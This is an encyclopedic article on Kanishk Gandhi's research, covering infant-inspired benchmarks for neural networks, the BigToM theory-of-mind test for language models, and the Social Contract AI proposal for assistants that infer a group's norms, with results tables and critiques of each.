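# Kanishk Gandhi on social reasoning in language models and Social Contract AI

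## From infant psychology to AI benchmarks, 2020–2023

Kanishk Gandhi is a computer scientist at Stanford University who uses methods from cognitive science to test and train artificial intelligence. He was previously at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, the pathology company PathAI, and New York University, where he worked with Brenden Lake and Moira Dillon. He then did his doctoral work at Stanford under Noah Goodman, and was also advised by Dorsa Sadigh and Tobi Gerstenberg. By August 2026, his Stanford profile listed him as a postdoctoral scholar, with Michael Bernstein as research mentor and Diyi Yang as faculty sponsor. On his website, he describes his interest as "building machines that understand people". Most of his work is collaborative. It runs from tests based on infant psychology, through BigToM (a test of how language models reason about other minds) and Social Contract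 AI (a proposal, with Jan-Philipp Fränken as first author, for assistants that infer a group's norms), to studies of how models learn to reason.

A few terms recur throughout this work. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training changes until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text, which lets it write. A base model has had only that training, and fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and to predict their actions from them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent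 wants from what it does. Inverse planning, a closely related method in cognitive science, assumes that the agent plans more or less sensibly and looks for the goal that best explains its path.

### A new word for a new object

The psychologists Markman and Wachtel showed children a cup and an object they had never seen, then asked for the "dax". Children who knew the word "cup" tended to pick the unfamiliar object. Psychologists call the assumption behind this choice mutual exclusivity, the idea that a thing that has a name does not need another. It is only a preference, since children must also learn that a Dalmatian is a dog, but it narrows down what a new word could mean.

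In *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020, Gandhi and Lake (2019) tested whether ordinary neural networks behave the same way. They made up 100 words and 100 objects and randomly paired each word with one object. Each network trained on 90 pairs and then received the ten remaining words. The training pairs didn't show which object each new word named, but a learner that had picked up the one-to-one pattern would put all its probability on the ten objects that still had no name. The mutual exclusivity score is the total probability that a network assigns to those ten objects, averaged over the ten new words. A perfect learner scores 1.0, and an untrained network, which spreads its guesses evenly, scores about 0.1.

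Gandhi and Lake tried more than 400 models, with different layers, activation functions, learning rates and regularizers, and none behaved like the perfect learner. In almost all of them the score fell during training, until the network put most or all of its probability on objects that already had names. The exception was a variant trained to favour spread-out predictions, whose score stayed at the level of an untrained network. Thousands of extra examples did not help either. These networks learn by raising the probability of the right answer, which in training is never a nameless object. Training therefore pushes the probability of nameless objects towards zero, which is the opposite of what the child does.

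How much this matters outside a toy vocabulary depends on how often new words go with new meanings. In roughly the first 4,000 sentences of a standard English–German translation dataset, a sentence with a new English word also had a new German word more than 90% of the time. A translation system would therefore benefit from the child's assumption early in training, but networks of the type used for translation learned the opposite.

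The comparison is a little unfair to the networks, though. A child can see the strange object on the table, but a network has only outputs that were never correct during training, and it must infer from the one-to-one pattern of the 90 training pairs that these unused outputs go with the new words. Gandhi and Lake limited their claim to standard architectures and allowed that other training objectives might give different results. *Deep daxes* (2020) soon argued that neural networks can develop mutual exclusivity through learning biases combined with pragmatic strategies, which involve reasoning about why a speaker chose a particular word.

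### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi then moved from words to goals, again using a developmental finding as the template. Infants cannot report what they expect, so in the violation-of-expectation method, psychologists show them a plausible event and an implausible one and time how long they look at each. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them. The method also works for a network that predicts what happens next in a video, because the size of its prediction error can stand in for looking time.

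Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) built a large set of such tests, the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, from silent animations of simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarization trials that show how an agent behaves, followed by a test trial that ends in either an expected or an unexpected way.

The preference task follows a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, in which five- and nine-month-old infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left and never for a bear on the right. In the BIB version, an agent, shown as a shape, travels eight times to the same one of two objects, which stays in about the same place. Then the objects swap positions. In the expected outcome, the agent takes a new path to its usual object. In the unexpected outcome, it follows its old path and reaches the other object instead.

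The designers deliberately made the unexpected outcome look more like what came before, so an observer that tracks only positions and movements will find it more natural than the expected one. Only an observer that has recognized the agent's goal will be surprised by it.

BIB poses five questions about a system that watches these scenes:

- Does it represent an agent as preferring an object, as opposed to a location?
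- Does it tie that preference to the particular agent, so that it has no firm expectation about a newcomer?
- Does it understand that an agent may settle for the other object when a wall encloses the preferred one?
- Does it treat fetching a key to remove a barrier as a means to an end, and so expect the agent to skip the key when no barrier is in the way?
- Does it expect an agent that has moved efficiently to go on doing so, without expecting the same of one that has taken pointless detours?

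Models first train on 28,000 background episodes that show the elements of the tests separately: an agent walks to a single object, an agent chooses between two objects right beside it, one agent replaces another, or an agent uses a key to leave an enclosure. All of these episodes end as expected. To pass the tests, a model has to combine these elements in situations it has not seen.

Gandhi and colleagues tested three main baselines, all modelled on an earlier "machine theory of mind" network that condenses an agent's past behaviour into a summary and predicts from it. BC-MLP and BC-RNN predicted the agent's next action and differed in how they processed the past trials, while Video-RNN predicted the next video frame. A model scores a point when its largest prediction error is higher on the unexpected ending than on the expected one, so guessing scores 50%.

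On the preference task, the three models scored 26.3%, 48.3% and 47.6%. The two models near 50% mostly predicted that the agent would go to whichever object was closer. BC-MLP scored far below chance because it had learned that agents prefer particular places, which is the error the task was designed to expose. On the multi-agent task, the models scored 48.7%, 48.2% and 50.3%.

The averages for efficient movement, between 82.5 and 88.8%, were misleadingly high. All three models scored above 92% when they only had to favour a short path over a long one, but they scored 73.8, 56.5 and 50.1% when they had to distinguish an agent that had moved efficiently from one that had taken detours. The models had learned that things on this grid take short paths, and they mostly applied this rule regardless of what an agent had done before. The results were similar on the key task, where the video model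 scored 99.7% with no barrier present, when heading straight for the object is always right, and 62.9% when the barrier sometimes blocked the way.

### What infants did with the same videos

The 2021 paper based its account of infants on earlier studies that used hands, puppets and other displays. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) addressed the open question of whether infants would respond the same way to faceless shapes on a grid. They showed the videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. Caretakers kept their eyes closed, and the experimenter timing the infant's gaze did not know which ending was on the screen. The first experiment had 26 infants and two tasks. The second followed a preregistered plan and had 58 infants and 288 sessions. It used six tasks because the researchers split the efficiency question in two.

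Infants passed two of the six tests. In the preference test, they looked longer when the agent went to the new object in the old place (p = .049 in the larger experiment, p = .040 in the smaller). They also looked longer when a previously efficient agent took a needlessly long path (p = .008 and p = .016). The preference result only narrowly met the usual .05 threshold, but it did so in both experiments.

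On the other four tasks, looking times did not differ reliably. Infants showed no more surprise when the familiar agent switched objects than when a newcomer did; if anything, they looked longer at the newcomer (p = .071), perhaps because it was new. It made no reliable difference whether the preferred object was walled in (p = .891) or whether the trip to the key was unnecessary (p = .853). Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the rearranged walls may have made the test scene look like a different place, and that infants had no way of knowing what the key did. Earlier studies that found an understanding of tools had used familiar actions, such as pulling a cloth to bring a toy closer, or had let infants try the tool first.

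The remaining task concerned agents that had moved inefficiently from the start. Stojnić and colleagues write that infants expected even these agents to become efficient in a new setting, while the networks did not. The evidence for the claim about infants is weak. Their looking times on the task did not differ reliably (p = .119). Their responses to efficient and inefficient agents did not differ significantly either, but this does not show that the responses were the same.

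The contrast on preference is firmer. Infants expected the agent to pursue an object, while the three networks predicted that it would pursue a place or predicted neither. Across the six tasks, the networks' surprise scores differed from the infants' by 0.297 to 0.492 on a standardised scale. An imaginary observer that reacted to nothing would be closer to the infants, at 0.143. The networks did poorly, but this result also reflects how mild the infants' reactions were on most tasks.

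### Later attempts on the benchmark

Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, came close to a perfect score by writing the relevant psychology into the model. Their program assumes that every agent has some preference among objects and some degree of efficiency, β, and it estimates both from the eight familiarization trials. The agent then chooses action a in state s with probability

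π(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′)),

where Q(s, a) is minus the cost of reaching the goal by way of that action and the sum runs over all available actions. With β at zero the agent wanders at random, and as β grows it approaches the shortest path. If a wall encloses an object, the program strikes that object off the list of possible goals. It registers surprise when its estimate of the goal or of the efficiency shifts sharply during the test trial, or when the agent does something that no estimate explains well.

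This model scored 99.7% on the preference task and 99.2% on the multi-agent task. However, it received the objects' positions and identities directly instead of pixels, and its developers tuned the final plausibility judgement on their own synthetic data. The result shows that the concepts BIB's designers had in mind are sufficient for the tests, but leaves open whether a system could learn them by watching.

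Hein and Diepold (2023) made the first real advance on that question in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*. They trained a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of earlier frames bear on the next one. It reached 81 to 82% on the preference task, depending on how they measured surprise, but stayed at chance on the multi-agent task. It fell well below chance on the inefficient-agent task because its surprise score was higher for detours by an agent that had always made them. Hein and Diepold point out that this is closer to the infants' pattern than the "correct" answer is, so higher accuracy on BIB doesn't always mean closer resemblance to infants.

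They also found that the model took shortcuts. In the key task, it usually predicted that the key would vanish on the first step, though the agent had not yet collected it. In the background videos, the key always lies right beside the agent, so it vanishes almost at once.

*Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) introduced IRENE, a network that learns from examples but takes as input a graph of the objects in each frame and their spatial relations, built from the data files that accompany the videos. IRENE reached 74.9% on the multi-agent task and 85.7% on telling irrational agents from rational ones, both the best results for a learned model at that point. It scored 48.5% on preference.

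The table gives the percentage of pairs each model judged correctly, next to the infants' result in the larger experiment. A learned model's surprise is measured as its largest single prediction error.

| Task | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian model | Infants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 | surprised |
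| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 | no reliable difference |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 | no reliable difference |
| Efficient path | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 | surprised |
| Irrational agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 | no reliable difference |
| Instrumental action (average) | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 | no reliable difference |

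These figures support only a narrower version of the claim that learned models lack infants' intuitions. The video transformer also passes the two tasks that infants passed. The 2021 failures were specific to particular networks, and nothing suggests that models can't acquire these intuitions by learning from video.

It is less clear whether the later models have the concepts. IRENE does well at identifying which agent prefers which object but no better than chance at recognising that agents prefer objects at all, which is odd because the first ability should require the second. When Bortoletto and colleagues gave it only the relations between neighbouring objects, its multi-agent score rose to 98.2% while its score on efficient paths fell to 31.7%. The multi-agent result probably comes from something other than a grasp of preferences. All these networks are also small (the video transformer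 has about 770,000 parameters) and trained on little besides BIB's cartoons, so their scores are weak evidence about the large general-purpose models of 2026.

BIB also left out beliefs, which its designers named as the natural next step. Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024), in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, a project of Lake and Dillon's without Gandhi, added eight tasks in the same format. In one task, an agent leaves and a second agent moves the first agent's goal object to another room. The first agent returns with a false belief about where the object is, so it should search the original room. Their transformer did better on BIB than the 2021 baselines but poorly on the new tasks. Others have applied the approach to text. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) turns classic infant and child experiments into questions for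 "baby" language models, which are trained on material such as caregivers' talk with children.

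## Testing whether language models understand other minds, 2023 onwards

Psychologists have long tested children's understanding of beliefs with short stories, which language models can also read. In an unexpected-transfer task, one person puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another person moves it. The child has to say where the first person will look for it. In an unexpected-contents task, a container holds something other than what its label suggests, and the child has to say what a newcomer will think is inside. Both tasks test whether the child understands that someone else can hold a false belief, for example because they did not see a change.

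### The dispute of early 2023

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 tasks of these two types to several models. Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories, to lower the risk that the stories were in the models' training data. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with the word "chocolate" on its label and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from November 2022, assigned a 99% probability to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". It solved 93% of the tasks, which Kosinski compared to the performance of nine-year-olds. Models released before 2022 solved very few. Kosinski concluded that something like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

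The same month, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed small details of the stories. When the bag was made of transparent plastic, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. The model gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, although he had moved it himself.

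Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably not learned to multiply and should not be given a score of 99%. Kosinski's revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), added three true-belief controls to each task, such as a story in which Sam looks inside the bag first. GPT-3.5 now solved only 20% of the tasks, while the newer GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds.

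Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, found fault with both kinds of test. Gandhi and Fränken, who contributed equally, wrote the paper with Tobias Gerstenberg and Noah Goodman. Kosinski's original stories were few, and they resembled well-known psychology experiments so closely that a model might succeed by drawing on its training data. The altered stories had too few controls to show where a model went wrong. For example, a model may fail the transparent-bag story only because it doesn't infer that people can see through transparent things. When the researchers added a sentence stating this, GPT-4 succeeded on such stories. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, later reached a similar conclusion.

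This explains only some of Ullman's cases. Mark doesn't need to see through anything to know where he put the cat. Ullman also counts reasoning about what a person can see as part of theory of mind, so failing to infer that someone can see through transparent plastic is not obviously a separate problem.

### How BigToM works

The researchers responded by building a new benchmark, BigToM, in three stages. They began with a causal template, a fixed graph of story variables (desire, percept, belief, action). In this graph, a person's perceptions shape her beliefs, and her beliefs and desires together shape her actions.

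GPT-4 then filled in the template, one sentence per variable. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk to make a drink, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. GPT-4 also wrote one sentence in which Noor sees the swap and another in which she does not, and it wrote what she would do in each case. For the controls, it wrote an irrelevant event to replace the swap, such as a musician starting to play.

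In the last stage, the researchers combined these sentences into 25 conditions for each of 200 filled templates, giving 5,000 test items. Two versions of a story can differ by a single sentence, which makes it easier to trace a wrong answer to its cause.

The main conditions test three inferences:

- **Forward belief:** the story reveals whether Noor saw the swap, and the model has to say what she believes is in the pitcher.
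- **Forward action:** the story gives the same information, but the model has to predict what Noor will do, which means working out her belief on the way.
- **Backward belief:** the story reports what Noor does but not whether she saw the swap, and the model has to infer her belief.

Each inference comes in two versions, one of which explicitly states Noor's initial belief that the pitcher holds oat milk.

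The backward inference is a small case of inverse planning, and Bayes' rule shows how it works. As an illustration, suppose that Noor uses the pitcher with probability 0.9 if she believes it holds oat milk and 0.2 if she believes it holds almond milk. Suppose also that, before she acts, the two beliefs are equally likely. If she then uses the pitcher,

P(oat | uses) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

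The answer depends on the starting probabilities. A reader who thinks Noor probably noticed the swap, and so starts with only a 0.3 probability that she believes the milk is oat milk, ends up at 0.66. The story leaves open whether she noticed, so even a careful reader can't be certain.

### What the models of 2023 could do

A model that overlooked the swap would answer "oat milk" every time and get every false-belief item right. BigToM therefore counts a false-belief answer only if the model also gets the matching true-belief item right. Each question has two options, so guessing gives a paired score of about 0.25.

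The table shows the paired scores of models that received no worked example. The first number in each cell is for stories that leave the initial belief unstated, and the second is for stories that state it.

| Model | Forward belief | Forward action | Backward belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .97 / .90 | .79 / .90 | .40 / .40 |
| Claude 1.3 | .81 / .59 | .27 / .42 | .33 / .15 |
| Claude 2 | .68 / .52 | .34 / .47 | .39 / .24 |
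| text-davinci-003 | .65 / .25 | .25 / .29 | .24 / .09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .53 / .31 | .17 / .20 | .18 / .07 |
| LLaMA 65B | .51 / .41 | .45 / .46 | .40 / .34 |

The model listed as text-davinci-003 solved 93% of Kosinski's original tasks, but it did no better than guessing on forward belief once the story stated the character's initial belief. Most of the other models also did worse on forward belief when the story stated the initial belief, apparently because they kept answering with that belief even after the character had seen the change.

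GPT-4 was far ahead on the forward inferences but not on the backward one, where LLaMA equalled it in one version. People also found the backward items hard. A sample of 20 people, who read stories with the initial belief stated, got 82% of the true-belief items and 72% of the false-belief items right. GPT-4 got 62% and 77%, so it did much worse than people on true beliefs and slightly better on false ones. Its paired score of .40 can't be compared directly with people's separate scores, but if people had answered both versions of every story at those rates, their paired score would have been between .54 and .72.

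However, the human participants had seen an example item. With one example, GPT-4's backward scores rose to .53 and .49, and to .58 and .65 when the example also spelled out the reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues cautioned against reading much into the second pair of scores, since a model can solve most items by imitating the reasoning in the example.

### A test written by a model

GPT-4 wrote the test and also scored highest on it. The researchers addressed this apparent circularity by arguing that writing the stories and answering the questions take different abilities. A model writing a story only has to describe what happens next at each step, while a model taking the test has to infer some of those steps, which are left out. GPT-4's low scores on the backward questions show that it could not reliably answer questions about stories it was able to write.

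They also had Claude 2 write a second set of 750 items from 30 templates. GPT-4 scored 85.8% on Claude 2's items and 86.1% on its own. Claude 2 scored 67.5% on the items it had written, so writing the test gave it no visible advantage.

This is a good reply to the charge of favouritism, though it works better for backward belief than for forward action. The model that fills in a template must already produce a sensible action for a character who missed the event, which is nearly the answer to the forward-action question. A second set also leaves out situations that neither model would generate.

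About 3% of the stories contained common-sense errors, and others are unclear. In one sample item, a neighbour replaces a parcel containing a book with one containing a scarf, and the owner retrieves the original parcel. The question is what she believes "the package" contains, but it is unclear which parcel this refers to. Still, when 200 people rated samples of items for clarity and coherence, they scored BigToM well above a large crowd-sourced test and slightly above stories by expert researchers.

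### The template applied to moral dilemmas and emotions

The template method works for any subject in which researchers can draw the relevant causes as a graph. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, applied it to moral judgement. Their OffTheRails benchmark has 50 scenarios and varies three features of each:

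- whether the harm is a means to the good outcome or a side effect of it;
- whether the harm was avoidable or would have happened anyway;
- whether the person acts or fails to prevent someone else's action.

The eight combinations give 400 items. In one scenario, an architect can improve a park, but the work will temporarily deprive residents of it. In the unavoidable version, the city has ordered construction there anyway.

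After a check with 80 people that the harms and benefits were well matched, another 100 people rated 80 items from ten scenarios on whether the action was permissible and whether the person intended the harm. They rated harm less permissible when it was a means (a difference of 0.09) and when it was avoidable (0.24), and in both cases they saw more intention behind it. GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed the same two patterns.

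Fränken and colleagues report no clear effect of acting rather than failing to act. They did estimate a small difference in permissibility, but in the opposite direction from their prediction, with acts slightly more acceptable than omissions (0.08, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.15). This may be because an "omission" here meant not stopping a colleague, rather than not stopping a natural process. GPT-4, which wrote the stories, could not reliably keep means and side effects apart when it wrote both versions at once, so the researchers had to request them separately.

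*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models reason about emotions. Its template is based on appraisal theory, the view in psychology that people's emotions depend on how they judge, or appraise, an event in light of their goals and expectations. In one example, a state college rejects Amy, who wanted to attend. The theory predicts that she will be disappointed if she thinks admission is mostly luck, and frustrated if she thinks she could have influenced the decision. In some items, the model receives the outcome and two appraisals and has to infer the emotion. In others, it receives the emotion and has to infer the outcome or one of the appraisals. The 1,280 items come from twenty background stories, each used with and without pictures of facial expressions.

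The researchers collected answers from 567 people, about 20 per item, and treated the majority answer as correct. This mattered because the theory's labels often differed from people's answers. On one set of emotion questions, people agreed with the theory 41% of the time and with each other 69% of the time.

On the other set of emotion questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the majority 62% of the time, close to the 64% for individual people and well above the 25% expected from guessing. It did better than people at inferring whether Amy felt in control (87% against 73%), but worse at inferring whether a character felt safe (61% against 70%). Across the three models in the study, chain of thought raised agreement by 6.9 percentage points.

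The score measures agreement with the most popular answer, so a model that always picked that answer would score 100%, while every person with a minority view lowers the human score. On the question of control, Claude was better than a typical person at predicting what most people would say. This doesn't show that it understood any one person's feelings better.

### Newer models and harder tests

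BigToM no longer separates the leading models. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 average 95 to 99% on a corrected version. A plain average is more lenient than the paired score, but these results leave little room for improvement. Yi, Zhu and colleagues left BigToM out of their experiments in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) for this reason.

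The same models did much worse on other tests. On a reworded version of ToMi, an older test about moved objects, o3-mini at its highest effort got 99.5% of the false-belief questions right but only 28.5% of the true-belief ones. It seems to have answered as if the character must be mistaken. BigToM's pairing rule would detect this error. On FANToM, which uses conversations that some participants partly miss, the models answered all the questions about a conversation correctly in 0 to 44% of cases.

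GPT-5 then closed much of this gap. In *Active Confusion Expression in Large Language Models* (Du, Hou and colleagues, 2025), it scored 98% on ToMi, 96% on Hi-ToM, which includes beliefs about other people's beliefs, and 94% on ExploreToM. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models assigned probabilities to the places where a character might look. GPT-5 put about 100% on the place that matched the character's belief, while GPT-4o put 43% there in one condition.

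Researchers have since made harder tests. On the 1,800 questions in *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), GPT-6 Sol scored 59.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.1%. Both models used a chain of thought but not their extended thinking mode, so these scores may understate what they can do. A prompting method called HOPTRACE raised both scores to about 71%.

Low scores on hard tests may not mean that a language model has trouble understanding other minds. Yi and colleagues had a language model translate each story into a list of formal actions, used an ordinary program to work out the state of the world after each action, and gave the result back to the model. The table shows how Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with and without this help.

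| Test | Chain of thought alone | With the program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA (one person's actions) | 69.4 | 90.9 | 82.5 |
| MuMa-ToM (several people) | 58.6 | 88.6 | 93.5 |
| FANToM (conversations) | 40.5 | 79.3 | 87.5 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly penalize poor reading and bookkeeping rather than poor reasoning about beliefs. This is slightly overstated, because their program also records who has seen each object and heard each remark. Working out who knows what is a large part of what a theory-of-mind test is meant to measure.

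### Do high scores amount to theory of mind?

The best evidence that language models understand other minds is the variety of tests that recent models pass, together with studies of their internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small models as they processed false-belief stories. The classifiers could identify the character's belief and the true state of the world separately. A model that merely matched the story to a familiar pattern would not need to represent the two separately. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open-weight models in which larger models were more sensitive to what characters know.

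However, the same survey notes that performance still breaks down under simple changes to a test's format, and that models which correctly predict someone's mental state do not always act on the prediction. Developers can also train on a public benchmark or on material like it, and BigToM has been public since 2023. Ullman had anticipated that models would pass, and argued that the same answer can justify different conclusions depending on what produced it, just as "have a nice day" means little when it comes from a recording. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend the approach that researchers take with animals, which is to rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations and build the case from several kinds of evidence.

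Current evidence suggests that leading models can work out what a character in a short story believes, even when the belief is false. They succeed on too many kinds of story for a few memorized examples to explain the results. It is less well established that they can follow several people through a long conversation and act on what those people believe. The BigToM paper called for tests in realistic interactions, and Gandhi's later work on predicting real people's dialogue moves in that direction.

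Accurate prediction has practical consequences whether or not it counts as theory of mind. A tutor who can tell what a student wrongly believes can correct the mistake, but a salesperson could use the same skill to exploit a customer's. In the BigToM paper, Gandhi and colleagues described the ability as a foundation for both useful applications and misuse. The study of emotions gives mental health support as an example of a useful application, and manipulation and deception as examples of misuse.

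## Aligning assistants with people's norms and principles, 2023–2026

BigToM's backward questions require a model to infer one person's belief from her actions. An assistant that joins a group must similarly infer from people's behaviour what they expect of one another. In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) proposed building assistants around this inference. Gandhi was one of eight co-authors.

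They contrasted the proposal with Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which people write the principles. A model drafts an answer, criticizes it against a written constitution, revises it, and trains on the revision. In a second stage, a model judges further answers against the constitution, and these judgements are used to train a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

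Fränken and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this approach. The writers' own preferences can slip into the constitution, and a fixed text may not make clear how to handle an ambiguous or unfamiliar request. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) develop the second point using the economic idea of an incomplete contract. No written objective can cover every situation. For example, in a rule against "harmful bias", the meaning of both words depends on the context.

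Social Contract AI (SCAI) gives the assistant only one fixed instruction, to find out the group's norms and act on them. The assistant still ends up with a written principle that is incomplete because it is short, but it can rewrite the principle as it sees more.

### How the assistant learns a norm

The researchers tested the idea in the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. The users were simulated: each was a copy of GPT-4 with a hidden policy such as "be selfish when making offers". The assistant started with a random policy, and each round went as follows:

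1. The users play eight games among themselves and two with the assistant, which proposes in one and responds in the other.
2. A language model reads the record of these games, together with the assistant's current principle, and writes a new principle that should make the assistant behave exactly like the users.
3. A second language model plays the assistant's next games by that principle. It sees neither the record nor the instructions that the first model received.

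Everything the assistant has learned therefore has to be written in a short text that a person can read and check. The prompt also calls for a general principle that does not mention offers, amounts or currencies.

The researchers describe this as a form of inverse reinforcement learning that infers a group's norm instead of a single agent's goal. A few games are rarely enough to identify the norm, so they add posterior sampling. The agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis, draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, acts as if it were true, and updates on what happens. If it gives "selfish" a probability of 0.7 and "fair" 0.3, it acts selfishly in about seven rounds out of ten until new evidence changes the probabilities.

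In SCAI, writing a principle replaces the random draw. The system does not calculate the probabilities, but the researchers suggest that the language model implicitly does something equivalent. This is a loose interpretation. They ran GPT-4 at a temperature of zero, which makes it always pick the most likely next word, so the differences between runs presumably came from other things that varied, such as the currencies and amounts.

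### What the simulations found

Fränken and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five rounds for each setting. Selfish users offered nothing and altruistic users offered everything. When all users had the same policy, the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after one revision. The assistant learned more slowly when its copies, instead of the users, played each other in the eight games, because those games carry less information about the norm.

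This was an easy test. The users never varied, and the prompt told the model to push the principle "to the extreme", which suits the selfish and altruistic policies because both are extremes. The prompt also said that the users shared a principle, and such a hint can matter a great deal. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) had eight models reply in a group chat whose members followed an unstated norm. Without a hint, the replies fitted the norm in 33.2% of the 38 scenarios on average. When the prompt mentioned that there might be a norm, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 36.8% to 84.2% and Claude Fable 5's from 47.4% to 81.6%, though several other models barely improved.

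SCAI's assistant also learned more slowly when the way users spoke clashed with their policy. In one example, a proposer gives away all 16 dollars and calls the responder an "ungrateful swine". With these rude altruists, the assistant's offers moved towards theirs but had not fully matched them after five rounds. Flattering language from selfish users had a similar effect.

Separating a norm from the habits that happen to accompany it is still difficult. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, put a small newcomer model into a group of models that shared their reasoning only with members that followed an arbitrary rule, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because". The newcomer did better with an added component for inferring norms. But when the group also had irrelevant habits, the newcomer copied those too, even when the researchers penalized it.

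### Groups that disagree

Some simulated groups mixed the two policies. With 80% selfish users and 20% altruists, the assistant ended up selfish in about 80% of runs and altruistic in about 20%, where it adopted the minority's norm for everyone. The average offer across runs was about 20%, the same as the average among users, but no single run settled on that offer.

The assistant would follow a randomly chosen user's own norm with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Always following the majority would raise this to 0.8, but the assistant would then never follow the minority's norm. A compromise offer of 20% every time would match no user's norm. SCAI's procedure resembles an election decided by drawing one ballot at random, which gives each side a fair chance but can leave most people with a policy they reject. Fränken and colleagues suggest that an assistant could learn several policies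 within one run, though it would then need a rule for choosing among them.

### Dollars and medicine

In another test, the assistant learned a selfish norm from games about dollars, but its offers became much more generous when it had to divide grams of medicine. The researchers had arbitrarily started it with an altruistic prior, which strongly influenced its behaviour with the unfamiliar good.

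In an exploratory run, Fränken and colleagues asked the assistant for its reasons. It offered 8 of 48 dollars but 22 of 33 litres of baby formula, and explained that formula matters for infants' well-being. They treat the change as limited generalization, which it is by the experiment's standard, since the principle was supposed to hold whatever the players were dividing. But the change could also be sensible. People who bargain hard over money may well think it wrong to do so over baby formula, and the assistant had never seen the group divide any.

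However, the evidence that the assistant showed good sense is weak. Its generosity matched a default the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and a selfish default might have led to the opposite result. They also saw similar effects when no infant's health was at stake and they changed only the amount, from under 1,000 to figures such as two billion. A better test would compare the assistant's offers of formula with how the same users divide it.

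### Should an assistant adopt the norm it finds?

Even a perfect inference would only show what a group does. The SCAI prompt includes a warning that the principles "might not necessarily be the most ethically just ones", followed by an instruction to reproduce them. A group's norm may also harm outsiders, or members with little power to change it. The researchers assigned the simulated users their policies, so the users never gave the consent that the term "social contract" suggests.

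*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, by Levine, Franklin and colleagues, starts from what people would agree to. Noah Goodman is also a co-author of this paper, but Gandhi is not. In their account, a contract is an agreement that people freely join because each expects to gain from it. One way to find the best contract is to multiply everyone's gains and choose the option with the highest product. Suppose that two players divide $10, value money equally and get nothing without a deal. An even split scores 5 × 5 = 25 and a nine-to-one split scores 9 × 1 = 9. Giving everything to one player scores zero, so SCAI's selfish and altruistic norms are equally bad by this measure.

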